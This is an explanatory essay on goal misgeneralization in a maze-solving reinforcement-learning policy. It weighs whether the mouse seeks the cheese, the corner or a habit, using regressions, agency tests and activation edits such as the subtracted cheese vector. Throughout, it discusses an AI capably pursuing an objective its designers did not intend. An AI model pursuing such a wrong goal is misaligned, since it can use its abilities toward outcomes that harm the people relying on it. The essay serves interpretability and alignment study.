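# Using activation edits and behavioural tests to tell what a maze-solving network wants from what it can do

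## What are the goal and skill readings of the maze-solving mouse?

The maze-solving mouse is a small neural network that steers a cartoon mouse through a maze towards cheese. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers set by training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained this network and several others to study how agents go wrong in unfamiliar surroundings. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. According to the post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy*, when the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese, sometimes goes to the top-right corner, and very rarely gets stuck elsewhere in the maze.

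On a goal reading, the mouse goes to the corner because it is pursuing a target. On a skill reading, it goes there because of what it has learned to do or fails to do. It may have picked up a habit of movement, or it may overlook the cheese or take a wrong route to it. Researchers can test these readings by watching where the mouse goes in new mazes, or by altering the numbers inside the network while it runs. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made such alterations in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* and found that subtracting one pattern of activity makes the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. It is not obvious which method is the better guide to what the mouse wants. "Wants" here means only that a target steers the mouse and implies no feeling.

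### The agent and its training

Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen maze networks that differed only in the size of the region where the cheese could appear. The region ranged from the top right corner square alone to a 15 by 15 block in that corner, where the cheese could sit on any free square. Mini and colleagues worked mainly on the network trained with a 5 by 5 block.

The mouse was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and an algorithm makes the ones that led to reward more likely. Reaching the cheese ended the maze and earned a reward of 10. The mouse got no reward for being in the corner. Each step of delay reduced the reward's value by a tenth of a percent, so shorter routes were worth slightly more. Training ran for 200 million steps over 100,000 randomly generated mazes and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

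Training must have made the network respond to the cheese at least over the last few squares. The cheese could lie anywhere in a 5 by 5 block, so a mouse that headed for the corner square and ignored the cheese would often have walked past it. The mazes ranged from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, and in the smallest the block covers the whole maze. The mouse therefore practised fetching cheese from all over a tiny maze, but never from the far side of a large one.

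At every step the network receives a picture of the entire maze, 64 by 64 coloured pixels. The picture always shows a grid of 25 by 25 squares, with solid wall filling the space around smaller mazes, so each square is only two or three pixels wide. The network then gives a probability for each of five moves (up, right, down, left, stay put), and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A network like this, which turns an agent's observations into probabilities for its next move, is called a policy.

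This policy has no memory. It computes each move from the current picture alone, so a mouse that has just backed out of a dead end has no record of having been there. If the policy plans at all, it must work out its plan again at every step.

### Inside the network

The network has about 3.5 million parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. It computes in steps called layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Fifteen of the layers are convolutional, which means they slide a small window across a grid of numbers and compute a new number at every position. These layers are good at detecting a local pattern, such as a bit of wall or a patch of yellow, wherever it occurs in the picture.

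The network's activations are the numbers it computes as it turns a picture into a move. Unlike the weights, they change with every new picture. A convolutional layer arranges its activations in several grids, called channels. Most of the work on the mouse concerns a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. These grids roughly keep the layout of the maze. A number near the top left of a channel corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares across near the top left of the maze, so a researcher can see where in the maze a channel is active.

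An activation edit changes a network's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. The experimenter may overwrite one activation, add a fixed pattern to all of them, or copy some in from a run on another maze. The later layers then process the altered activations as if they had come from the picture. Unlike retraining, an edit doesn't permanently change the network, so the old behaviour returns when the edit is switched off.

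### One small maze

In an example maze seven squares wide and seven high, columns are numbered from the left and rows from the bottom. The mouse always starts in the bottom-left square. A passage leads two squares up and then two squares right, to column 3, row 3, where it forks. One branch zigzags up and right to the top-right corner, eight steps from the fork. The other goes down to the bottom row and then right to the bottom-right corner, six steps from the fork, where the cheese is. A few dead ends fill the remaining space.

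The cheese is now outside the 5 by 5 block where training would have put it. Researchers call the fork the decision square. It is where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split. A maze has at most one decision square, because the generator never builds loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. Some mazes have none. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, a mouse seeking the cheese and a mouse seeking the corner make the same moves until they reach the cheese, so an observer learns little from watching.

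Suppose that in the small maze the mouse climbs the staircase and leaves the cheese where it is.

### Four hypotheses

The mouse may have been after the cheese but lacked the skill to reach it. The network may detect cheese only weakly in places where it never appeared during training. Or it may detect the cheese well enough but be unable to work out a long path down and to the right, because it never needed one before. But a mouse that had merely lost its way might end up anywhere, so anyone who favours this hypothesis must also explain why the errors so often end in the same corner.

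The mouse may instead seek the corner itself. If so, it would take a detour to reach the corner and stay there once it arrived. Langosco and colleagues call this a location proxy, a place that stands in for the true source of reward because the two coincided throughout training.

The mouse may instead have only a habit of moving up and right. Every training maze started in the bottom left and ended near the top right, so this habit would have worked well even if the mouse had no destination. Langosco and colleagues use a separate term for this, "directional proxy". They apply it to another of their agents, which plays a side-scrolling game called CoinRun and seems to have learned to move right, although its designers intended it to collect a coin.

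The usual question, "does it want the cheese or does it go to the corner?", does not distinguish between the last two possibilities. A mouse that seeks the corner and a mouse that only has a habit of moving in that direction can take the same path, and in the small maze both would climb the staircase. To tell them apart, one has to change the maze, for example by walling up the staircase just beyond the fork, so that it becomes a dead end, and connecting the corner to the passage along the bottom row. A mouse that seeks the corner should then go down before it goes up, while a mouse with only the habit should climb into the dead end and stay there.

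The habit is not very believable in its crudest form, because random mazes twist and a mouse that could never step down or left would have failed many of its training mazes. Any serious version must let the mouse detect blocked passages and choose ones that eventually lead up and right. But the better the habit handles detours, the less it differs from pursuing a place. There may be no sharp line between the two, only a limit to the range of mazes the mouse can handle.

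The remaining hypothesis is that the mouse seeks cheese in some situations and the corner in others. Mini and colleagues take this view, describing the network as pursuing "multiple, context-dependent goals", with features of the maze influencing which one it follows. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of the same kind of maze policy, starts from a more specific version, in which the cheese influences the mouse only within a certain area around the cheese. The background is shard theory, which proposes that trained agents consist of many separate influences on decisions, each active in particular circumstances.

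Behaviour may be a poor way to distinguish this last hypothesis from the first. Suppose we move the cheese in the small maze along the bottom row until it is close to the fork, and the mouse now goes down to fetch it. Both hypotheses predict this result. The mouse may have two goals, with nearby cheese activating the cheese goal, or it may have one goal and weak eyesight, and go down because it can now see the cheese.

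Mixtures are also possible. The mouse might go for cheese when the cheese is near and otherwise follow a habit, without ever aiming for the corner.

### Goal misgeneralization

The mouse became a well-known example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent that learned to do well in training stays competent in new conditions but uses that competence for something other than what its designers intended. Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the agent "behaves competently, but toward the wrong objective". In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer performs competently in the new conditions.

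Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both failures in a single agent. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated three-dimensional world, which it learns to do by following an expert partner. When the experimenters turn its view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing sensible. When they leave its view alone but replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the wrong order, it follows that partner around every obstacle and collects repeated penalties. In this second case it can still move about skilfully, but it follows its partner when it should be looking for reward.

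A mouse that seeks the corner as a place seems to be a case of goal misgeneralization, and a mouse that cannot see the cheese seems to be a capability failure. A mouse with a habit is harder to classify. Langosco and colleagues count "move right" as a wrong objective too, since the agent pursues it capably. Shah and colleagues say their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or want to pursue it. Its behaviour only has to look like a good solution to some other task. A mouse can therefore meet the definition of goal misgeneralization even if nothing in its network represents the corner, so we cannot use the label to tell whether the mouse is seeking a place or following a habit.

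*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) also uses a stricter notion, in which an agent plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. Much of the disagreement about the mouse is easier to follow once you know which of the two notions each person is using.

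### Why the difference matters

Ngo and colleagues explain why the difference matters. They imagine an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcomes of its actions and one that scores those outcomes. Improving the predictions will probably fix some incompetence. But if the scores are wrong, better predictions can make the agent's behaviour worse, because it pursues the wrong goal more competently. The mouse's network isn't neatly divided this way, but the same reasoning applies. Sharper images or more practice on long routes should help a mouse that wants the cheese but fails to reach it, while a mouse that seeks the corner would just get there sooner.

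If the mouse has learned the wrong goal, the natural repair is to train it in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a way to find such mazes automatically, in a similar mouse world where the cheese is usually in the top left. An adversary looks for mazes in which the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible one. If the mouse ignores the cheese, those are the mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so the mouse trains on many of them. The same method would probably also help a mouse with poor sight or poor route-finding, since it would get practice at the skill it lacks. A successful repair therefore doesn't show whether the original fault was in the mouse's goal or its skills.

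The two failures also differ in how much harm they can do. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, whereas one that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. The mouse harms nobody when it goes to the wrong corner, but the worry is about more capable systems with the same fault. It would help to know in advance what those systems will do in conditions their training never covered, which is the problem Brown and Young set out to solve.

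How far anyone can know this is in dispute. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), nobody can yet show conclusively that the published examples of goal misgeneralization involve a learned goal, and in realistic settings a wrong goal will often come with a loss of capability. The mouse is one of the easier cases to test, because its world is small, it has few candidate targets, and an experimenter can redraw the maze so that the hypotheses make different predictions. If the experimenter removes the cheese, for instance, a mouse that seeks the corner should set off exactly as before, while one that seeks only cheese has nothing to steer by.

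## What does behaviour alone show?

Whether the mouse fetches cheese from an unfamiliar place depends heavily on where the cheese was during training. Langosco and colleagues found that when training always put the cheese in the top-right square, the mouse ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. The larger the block where training could put the cheese, the more often the mouse later fetched cheese from a random place, but it was still somewhat drawn to the corner until the block was quite large. Mini and colleagues report that the two networks trained with the smallest blocks, one and two squares across, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region. Alexander Turner, who supervised their project, still found a few videos in which a mouse trained with the largest block, 15 by 15, left the cheese alone.

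Langosco and colleagues describe the mouse's objective as reaching the upper right corner. They acknowledge that other objectives might explain the same behaviour, but say they only need one plausible wrong objective to exist. The maze videos support this limited claim, but don't show whether the mouse pursues a place at all. For the CoinRun agent, they went further and compared its moves with its own estimates of future reward.

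### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization includes a test for pursuit. It follows an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues and compares two explanations of a trajectory, which is the sequence of squares and moves that make up one run. An agent, in this sense, acts so as to collect some reward R. A device merely follows a fixed rule d that turns what it observes into a move. Since nobody knows beforehand which reward or which rule to try, the definition averages over many of each. With τ for the trajectory:

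p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent seeking R would produce this trajectory, and η_agt(R) is the probability assigned to R before seeing the trajectory. Multiplying the two and summing over all candidate rewards gives p_agt(τ), the probability of the trajectory if an agent produced it. The second line calculates p_dev(τ) in the same way for devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. The probability of each R after seeing the trajectory is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R), so one can also estimate which reward the agent seeks.

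They computed these quantities in a 20-by-20 grid. Each candidate reward gave 1 for standing on one particular square and 0 elsewhere. The agents took the best move some or most of the time and a random one otherwise, with all rates of randomness weighted equally. The devices observed only the kind of square in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal), so a device's whole rule fits in a four-entry table.

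| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal where training had it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moves, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moves, policy wanders | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a better explanation. In this comparison, the misgeneralizing policy is almost certainly an agent, and the odds are about 14 to 1 that the capability failure is a device.

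The result is less impressive than it looks. Langosco and colleagues generated these trajectories with a written procedure for each type instead of a trained network, and most people could tell the two types apart by eye. The misgeneralizing policy takes the shortest path to the old goal. The capability-failure policy moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses the one route it has memorised, which it then follows.

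The mouse is a harder case because, if it overlooks the cheese and follows a well-practised route to the corner without random moves, the formula would still count it as an agent. The candidate rewards do not include "seeks the cheese but cannot detect it", since random moves are the only incompetence the formula allows an agent. The devices do not include a good habit either, such as heading up and right but backing out of dead ends. A high probability of agency therefore means that a path looks more like a trip to some square than like the output of a four-entry table. Langosco and colleagues themselves warn that sensible prior weights for the objectives are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

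### Predicting the choice at the decision square

Mini and colleagues asked whether simple facts about a maze predict whether the mouse will get the cheese. They ran the network trained with cheese in the 5 by 5 block once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They excluded mazes with no decision square, and mazes with cheese inside the 5 by 5 block because those would resemble training. In the remaining 5,239 runs, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so it ignores misplaced cheese much less often than its reputation suggests. A useful predictor has to be right more than 71.4% of the time, since always guessing "reaches the cheese" would achieve that.

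They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability:

P(reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a feature of the maze and each b is a weight fitted to the data. A negative weight on a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows. Mini and colleagues penalised large weights, which pushes the weights of useless features to zero. They fitted the model on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest.

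The analysis started with eleven features. Ten were distances between landmarks, measured both in a straight line and in steps along the passages, and the eleventh was the cheese's position relative to the bottom-left of the grid. Six beat the 71.4% baseline when used alone, and all six were distances from the cheese to something else. The four distances between the decision square and the corner region, also used alone, did no better than guessing.

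Three distances held up through the later checks, and together they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

| Distance | Accuracy alone | Weight | Accuracy of the other two without it | Sign of the weight in 13 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% | Negative in all |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% | Negative in all |
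| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

Going from 71.4% to 82.4% removes a little over a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the program picks each move at random according to the policy's probabilities. Mini and colleagues take the result as evidence that the mouse's choice depends on context, which seems right. But the regression predicts only whether the mouse gets the cheese, and a mouse that misses the cheese doesn't always reach the corner either.

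### Distances that rise and fall together

Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between the two distances is 0.886. When predictors are this strongly correlated, a problem statisticians call multicollinearity, many different pairs of weights fit the data about equally well, so a weight can come out too large, too small or even with the wrong sign.

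A commenter raised the issue after the team's first analysis, which used four distances and reached 83.3% accuracy against a baseline of 69.1%. In that analysis, being farther from the corner seemed to make the mouse more likely to choose cheese, but the same distance had the opposite effect when it was the only one used. The team said this confused them. Peli Grietzer and Turner rechecked the statistics in a follow-up post, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), and dropped that distance because they judged its apparent effect to be an artefact.

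One check was the variance inflation factor, which measures how much the overlap between predictors inflates the uncertainty of a weight. It equals 1 / (1 − r²), where r² is the share of one predictor's variation that the others account for. Values above 4 are a warning sign. With all six successful distances in the model, two had factors above 107 because they measured almost the same thing, the distance from the cheese to the corner square and the distance from the cheese to the block around that square. With only the final three, the distance from cheese to corner had a factor of 1.05, close to the minimum of 1. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese had factors of about 4.65, still above the warning level.

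They also refitted the six-distance model on 2,000 random splits of the data and checked which weights changed sign. The weights on the final three distances never did. Regressions on 200 random selections of features gave much the same results.

The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is still doubtful, however. In the paper by Mini and colleagues, its weight is +0.523 in the six-distance model and −0.516 in the three-distance model, which would mean its sign changed. The +0.523 is probably a misprint, because the table in the follow-up post has −0.523 in the same place. A better reason for doubt is that when Grietzer and Turner repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, they could drop this distance without losing any accuracy. They call their evidence for the effect weak, and Turner regretted making it a headline result.

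The evidence for path length is stronger because it includes experiments. Grietzer and Turner edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing any straight-line distances, and this reliably made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese. They looked at the first move from the decision square, which matters because a longer route also gives a mouse that moves partly at random more chances to take a wrong turn. Similar edits to the straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results.

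### Weak desire or poor sight

Suppose that the straight-line effect is real after all. Mini and colleagues say that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, which makes it sound like a desire that nearby cheese arouses. But a mouse with one goal and weak eyesight would behave in the same way. Let s(d) be the chance that the network detects cheese at distance d, and w(d) the chance that it goes for cheese it has detected. An observer can measure only their product:

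P(goes for cheese at distance d) = s(d) × w(d)

If the mouse goes for the cheese in 60% of mazes at a given distance, it may detect the cheese every time and pursue it 60% of the time, or detect it 60% of the time and always pursue it when it does. Watching the mouse in more mazes gives a more precise estimate of the 60% but doesn't help to separate how often it detects the cheese from how often it pursues cheese it has detected.

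The network may have something like poor sight, even though it receives the whole maze in one picture and distant cheese looks no smaller than nearby cheese. Mini and colleagues note that each convolutional layer passes information only a short way, and that no layer connects everything to everything until the very end. Information about the cheese has to spread across the grid before the network can combine it with information about the mouse. Straight-line distance could therefore limit what the network can work out, whatever it is aiming for.

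The distance from the cheese to the corner is just as ambiguous, although its effect is much better established. Mini and colleagues describe one maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the top right, and another in which it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. The mouse may be most attracted to cheese where it brought reward in training, or it may be worse at detecting and reaching cheese elsewhere, because it practised only with cheese in that region. One commenter found the effect surprising, since a convolutional layer applies the same window everywhere and should detect cheese equally well in any part of the maze. That is a fair objection to the idea that the early layers miss the cheese, but a weaker one to the idea that the failure is in the last layers, which can treat each position differently.

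The effect of path length could also come from the network's goal, since an agent that discounts delayed reward should care less about distant cheese. But the discount in training was so small that cheese 40 steps away is still worth about 96% of cheese next to the mouse, and the corner is worth nothing. A mouse that had learned exactly what training rewarded would almost always make the trip. So either the network discounts distant cheese far more than training did, or it has trouble with long routes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* offers some evidence on route-finding. It describes channels that indicate which way to go and often point to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

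### Detours on the way to the corner

Behaviour gives stronger evidence against the idea that the mouse just has a habit of moving up and right. Each maze has only one direct route to the corner, so a mouse that gets there must have followed any stretches of that route that lead left or down.

By the end of training, Turner says, the networks got the cheese in nearly every maze. A habit of moving up and right could not have achieved that, even with a little randomness. Imagine a mouse that tries to move up 47.5% of the time, right 47.5%, left 2.5% and down 2.5%, and stays where it is when it hits a wall. Suppose the only way on is a passage that runs left for two squares and then turns up. After one step left, the mouse is 19 times as likely to step back as to step on. On average it needs 840 moves to reach the turn, or about 16,000 if the passage runs left for three squares. An attempt at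 a maze ends after 500 moves, according to *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), a study of a closely related maze task.

The argument doesn't prove that the mouse is heading for a place, because the mouse might still be following the more elaborate kind of habit that copes with blocked passages. Some evidence does favour a place. Small mazes fill only part of the picture, so the position of the top-right square varies, and the network has to take account of the maze's layout to find it. But the mouse often fails to reach that square. In one maze that Mini and colleagues show, it heads for the top right and stops short of the corner, and in another it settles towards the bottom right. They at first treated such cases as exceptions to a simple account with one cheese goal and one corner goal, but later called this a mistake.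 They still think the mouse has some kind of top-right goal, but that its goals are richer than those two.

### The case for several goals

Turner concludes that the network with the 5 by 5 block learned several context-dependent goals, not all of which would maximise reward on their own. This conflicts with the common assumption that training selects a goal that earns full reward, and that when several goals would do so, the network may end up with any of them. The assumption works for the network whose cheese was always in the top-right square, because going to that square and going to the cheese earned the same reward. It fails for the network with the 5 by 5 block, because the mouse seems to pursue the corner even though going there would often have missed the cheese during training.

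This is a good argument against the idea that the mouse only seeks the corner, and it doesn't depend on how many people hold the view of training that Turner attacks. A commenter objected that hardly anyone does, since everyone expects the network's design to influence what it learns in ways other than breaking ties.

It is less clear that the argument establishes more than one goal. "Go to the top-right region, then go to the cheese" would have earned full reward, but it can be read as a single goal combined with a good guess about where to look. Someone who wants their keys and walks to the usual drawer does not have a separate desire for the drawer. If the drawer is empty, we would expect them to look elsewhere. A mouse that stays in the corner while the cheese is in plain view fails this test, but only if it can detect the cheese from there. The test also assumes that the mouse can remember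 having looked, which it can't.

Grietzer and Turner also consider whether one fixed scale of values could explain the choices. An agent that assigns one value to the cheese and another to the corner, and discounts both for delay, should respond only to the number of steps to each. But the straight-line distance between cheese and corner also strongly affects the mouse's choices, which counts against this explanation. They then propose a more elaborate agent that gains value on every turn for being near the top right, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future and doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. They doubt that it would predict the mouse's choices well, but say it deserves a fair test. They concede that data from decision squares alone can't show whether the mouse changes its priorities along the way, because that requires looking at more than one moment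 in the same maze.

A commenter on their post offered another version of the skill reading, suggesting that the network or its training task might be too simple to reveal much and that a stronger agent would just find the cheese. Turner replied that the network was clearly strong enough for its task, because a version with a quarter of the channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time. This shows that the network had more capacity than the training mazes required, but not whether it ever learned to reach cheese on the far side of a large maze, which it had no practice doing.

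### How much watching can reveal

Some of this uncertainty would remain even if the mouse were perfectly competent. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an agent's choices in a new environment after watching it for as long as they like in its training environment. They assume that the agent always chooses what it expects to work best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the training environment.

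Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In its training environment, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that the AI might have, both of which predict the same results in the training environment. For the new patients, the first set implies success rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, while the second implies 80% for treatment 0 and 40% for treatment 1. The AI would choose treatment 1 if it held the first set of beliefs and treatment 0 if it held the second, and its behaviour in training doesn't show which set it holds.

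They prove when an observer can rule a choice out. In the simplest case, with an outcome Y that is either a success (1) or a failure (0), and a new situation that fixes some condition z, the observer can rule out choice d* only if some other choice d satisfies:

P_d(Y = 1, z) > P_d*(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

The left side is the worst that d could do in the new situation, given what the observer has seen, and the right side is the best that d* could do. If z was common in training, the two sides may be far enough apart to settle the question. If z was rare, the right side is close to 1 and almost nothing can exceed it. The mouse is the extreme case because cheese far from the corner never occurred in its training. By this reasoning, nobody could have predicted where it would go when the cheese moved, however long they watched it in training mazes.

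In two further cases, the observer can't rule out any choice. In the first, the agent knows that something has changed, but the change is unspecified. In the second, the agent has learned to value a stand-in for the intended reward, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. In the medical example, some predictive information remains if the stand-in agrees with the real outcome at least 90% of the time when that outcome is good.

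These are worst cases. They allow every set of beliefs that fits the data, however contrived, while a scientist would usually prefer the simpler ones. Maze researchers can also move the cheese and watch again, which is how they learned about the corner. But the theorems assume an agent that makes no mistakes. If the mouse may also be bad at detecting cheese or finding routes, even more explanations fit the same behaviour.

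### Measuring ability separately

One approach is to measure what an agent can do and then see how much of that ability it uses. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tried something like this with an experiment that Langosco and colleagues had run on another maze agent. That agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the game shrinks its picture before the network receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore have chosen the yellow gem partly because it had trouble seeing the line.

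Researchers built a simpler version of the maze task with clearly visible objects and trained over 1,000 agents on it. They plotted each agent's preference against its capability. Preference was the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. They counted 80% as a full preference, because an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time. Capability was the average number of steps the agent took to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps, and one moving at random took 96.

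Most agents stayed capable and preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, even though they differed from the others only in the random numbers used to start their training. Screens make yellow from red and green, and the agents seem to have learned to find the yellow line mainly through one of those two colours. Against a black background, an agent that relies on red can detect a yellow gem but not a green line, so it goes to the gem because it can't see the line. The capability score doesn't reveal this, because the agent goes straight to the gem and arrives in about four steps. Detecting the problem would require measuring the agent's ability to reach the green line in particular.

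Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tie ability to the task in this way, and theirs is probably the best behavioural answer so far. They define goal-directedness as the share of its possible improvement over random behaviour that an agent actually achieves:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π_c] − E[R_π₀])

E[R_π] is the agent's average score on a task, E[R_π₀] is the average score from choosing at random, and max E[R_π_c] is the best average score possible with the agent's abilities, c. The formula gives 0 for an agent that does no better than chance and 1 for an agent that makes full use of its abilities, even if it does the task badly.

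In one study, researchers estimated the best score a language model could get on a task by splitting the task into parts and testing each part alone. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks it believes are tallest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. So the models could have measured more carefully, and their towers were poor partly because they didn't use an ability they had.

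The method needs tasks that divide cleanly into parts, and it measures pursuit only of the goal named in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that a model may be pursuing some other aim from its training, such as finishing quickly. The mouse has no prompt, but an experimenter could choose "reach the cheese" as the goal and measure how fully the mouse pursues it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the mouse reaches the cheese in 50% of mazes where one branch leads to the cheese and another to the corner, that random moves would succeed in 10%, and that the mouse succeeds in 90% when the corner branch is walled off. Its goal-directedness would be (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5, and it would seem to be using only half its ability. But with the wall in place, the mouse no longer has to work out which branch leads to the cheese. If it lacks that skill, the 90% overstates its ability in the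 original mazes, and the 0.5 wrongly suggests a lack of motivation.

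## What happens when the cheese direction is subtracted or added?

An activation edit leaves the maze unchanged, whereas walling off a passage changes both what the mouse has to do and what it can choose. In an October 2023 paper, Mini and colleagues made the mouse ignore the cheese by subtracting an activation pattern called the cheese vector. Adding the same vector barely increased the mouse's pursuit of cheese. Adding a second vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner, but subtracting that one was ineffective.

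### How to make a cheese vector

The experimenter starts with two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, and with the mouse in its starting square in both. They run the network on each picture and record the 32,768 activations at a layer about halfway through. The cheese vector is the activations with cheese minus the activations without it. According to Turner, the team chose this layer by subtracting the vector at every available layer and picking the one that seemed interesting.

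Let A(m, c, x) stand for the activations at that layer when the maze has layout m, the cheese is at c and the mouse is at x. With s for the starting square and ∅ for no cheese, the cheese vector is:

C = A(m, c, s) − A(m, ∅, s)

The experimenter computes C once for each maze. At every step the mouse then takes in that maze, the program adds a multiple of C to the activations before the later layers process them:

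A′(m, c, x) = A(m, c, x) + α × C

The coefficient α is −1 for subtracting the vector and +1 for adding it. Mini and colleagues tried other values and found no appreciable difference. C does not change as the mouse moves, so the edit adds the same constants to the layer whether the mouse is next to the cheese or on the other side of the maze.

Suppose the layer had only two activations and that, with the mouse at the start, they were (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without it. The cheese vector is then (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Subtracting it while the cheese is present and the mouse is still at the start gives (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2), which is what the network computes when there is no cheese. The same is true of the real network, since A − (A − B) = B, where A is the layer's activations with cheese and B is its activations without it. Everything that reaches the later layers comes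 through this one, so the network gives the same move probabilities as it would in a maze without cheese. At the starting square, subtracting the vector therefore has the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture, so its success there is trivial.

### Why it is not trivial elsewhere

Once the mouse moves, subtracting the vector is no longer guaranteed to give the activations for the maze without cheese. Suppose the mouse is now in the top-right corner, where the activations with cheese are (0, 0). Subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), but the activations for the same picture without cheese might be (−1, 0).

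We can write down the size of the mismatch. Let D(x) be the difference the cheese makes to the activations when the mouse is at x:

D(x) = A(m, c, x) − A(m, ∅, x)

The cheese vector is D(s), the difference at the starting square. After subtraction, the edited activations differ from the true no-cheese activations by:

A′(m, c, x) − A(m, ∅, x) = D(x) − D(s)

The edit therefore removes the cheese exactly only if the cheese changes the network's activations in the same way wherever the mouse is. If the network had instead recorded the cheese's position relative to the mouse, such as four squares to its left, a vector computed with the mouse at the start would have been wrong almost everywhere else.

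The network's design makes some agreement likely, however. Each activation at this layer depends on only part of the picture. Cheese in the middle of the picture can affect about 100 of the 256 activations in a channel, and cheese in a corner only about 25. Activations that the cheese can't affect contribute nothing to D(x) or D(s). Those that depend on the cheese but not on the mouse's starting or current position contribute equally to both. A mismatch can therefore come only from activations that depend on both the cheese and at least one of those two positions. This makes it less surprising that one vector works throughout a maze. The mismatch is probably worst when the mouse is close to the cheese, which is also where the unedited mouse is most likely to go for it.

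### The effect in 100 mazes

Mini and colleagues tested the edit in 100 mazes. They put the mouse at the decision square, where the path forks, and recorded the probability the network gave to the first move towards the cheese, with and without the edit. Subtracting the vector reduced the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to the move towards the top-right corner, while the probability of staying put or turning back hardly changed. The probability of moving towards the cheese rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005.

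These are probabilities for a single move, so they aren't directly comparable with the 71.4% of runs in which the mouse reached the cheese in the behavioural study. But we can read them straight from the network's output. An observer who only sees the mouse turn right at the fork would need many runs to tell whether the network gave that move a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

The edited mouse still follows the passages competently, but it goes to the top-right region instead of the cheese. In some mazes it moves just as it would with no cheese there, though in a few its moves differ.

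Adding the vector barely changed the probability of moving towards the cheese. The median was already 0.81, but a lack of room to rise can't be the full explanation, because the mouse failed to get the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes in the larger behavioural sample, and in mazes like those there should be plenty of room. The team had first supposed that the vector carried a general motivation to seek cheese, but gave up this idea when adding it had so little effect.

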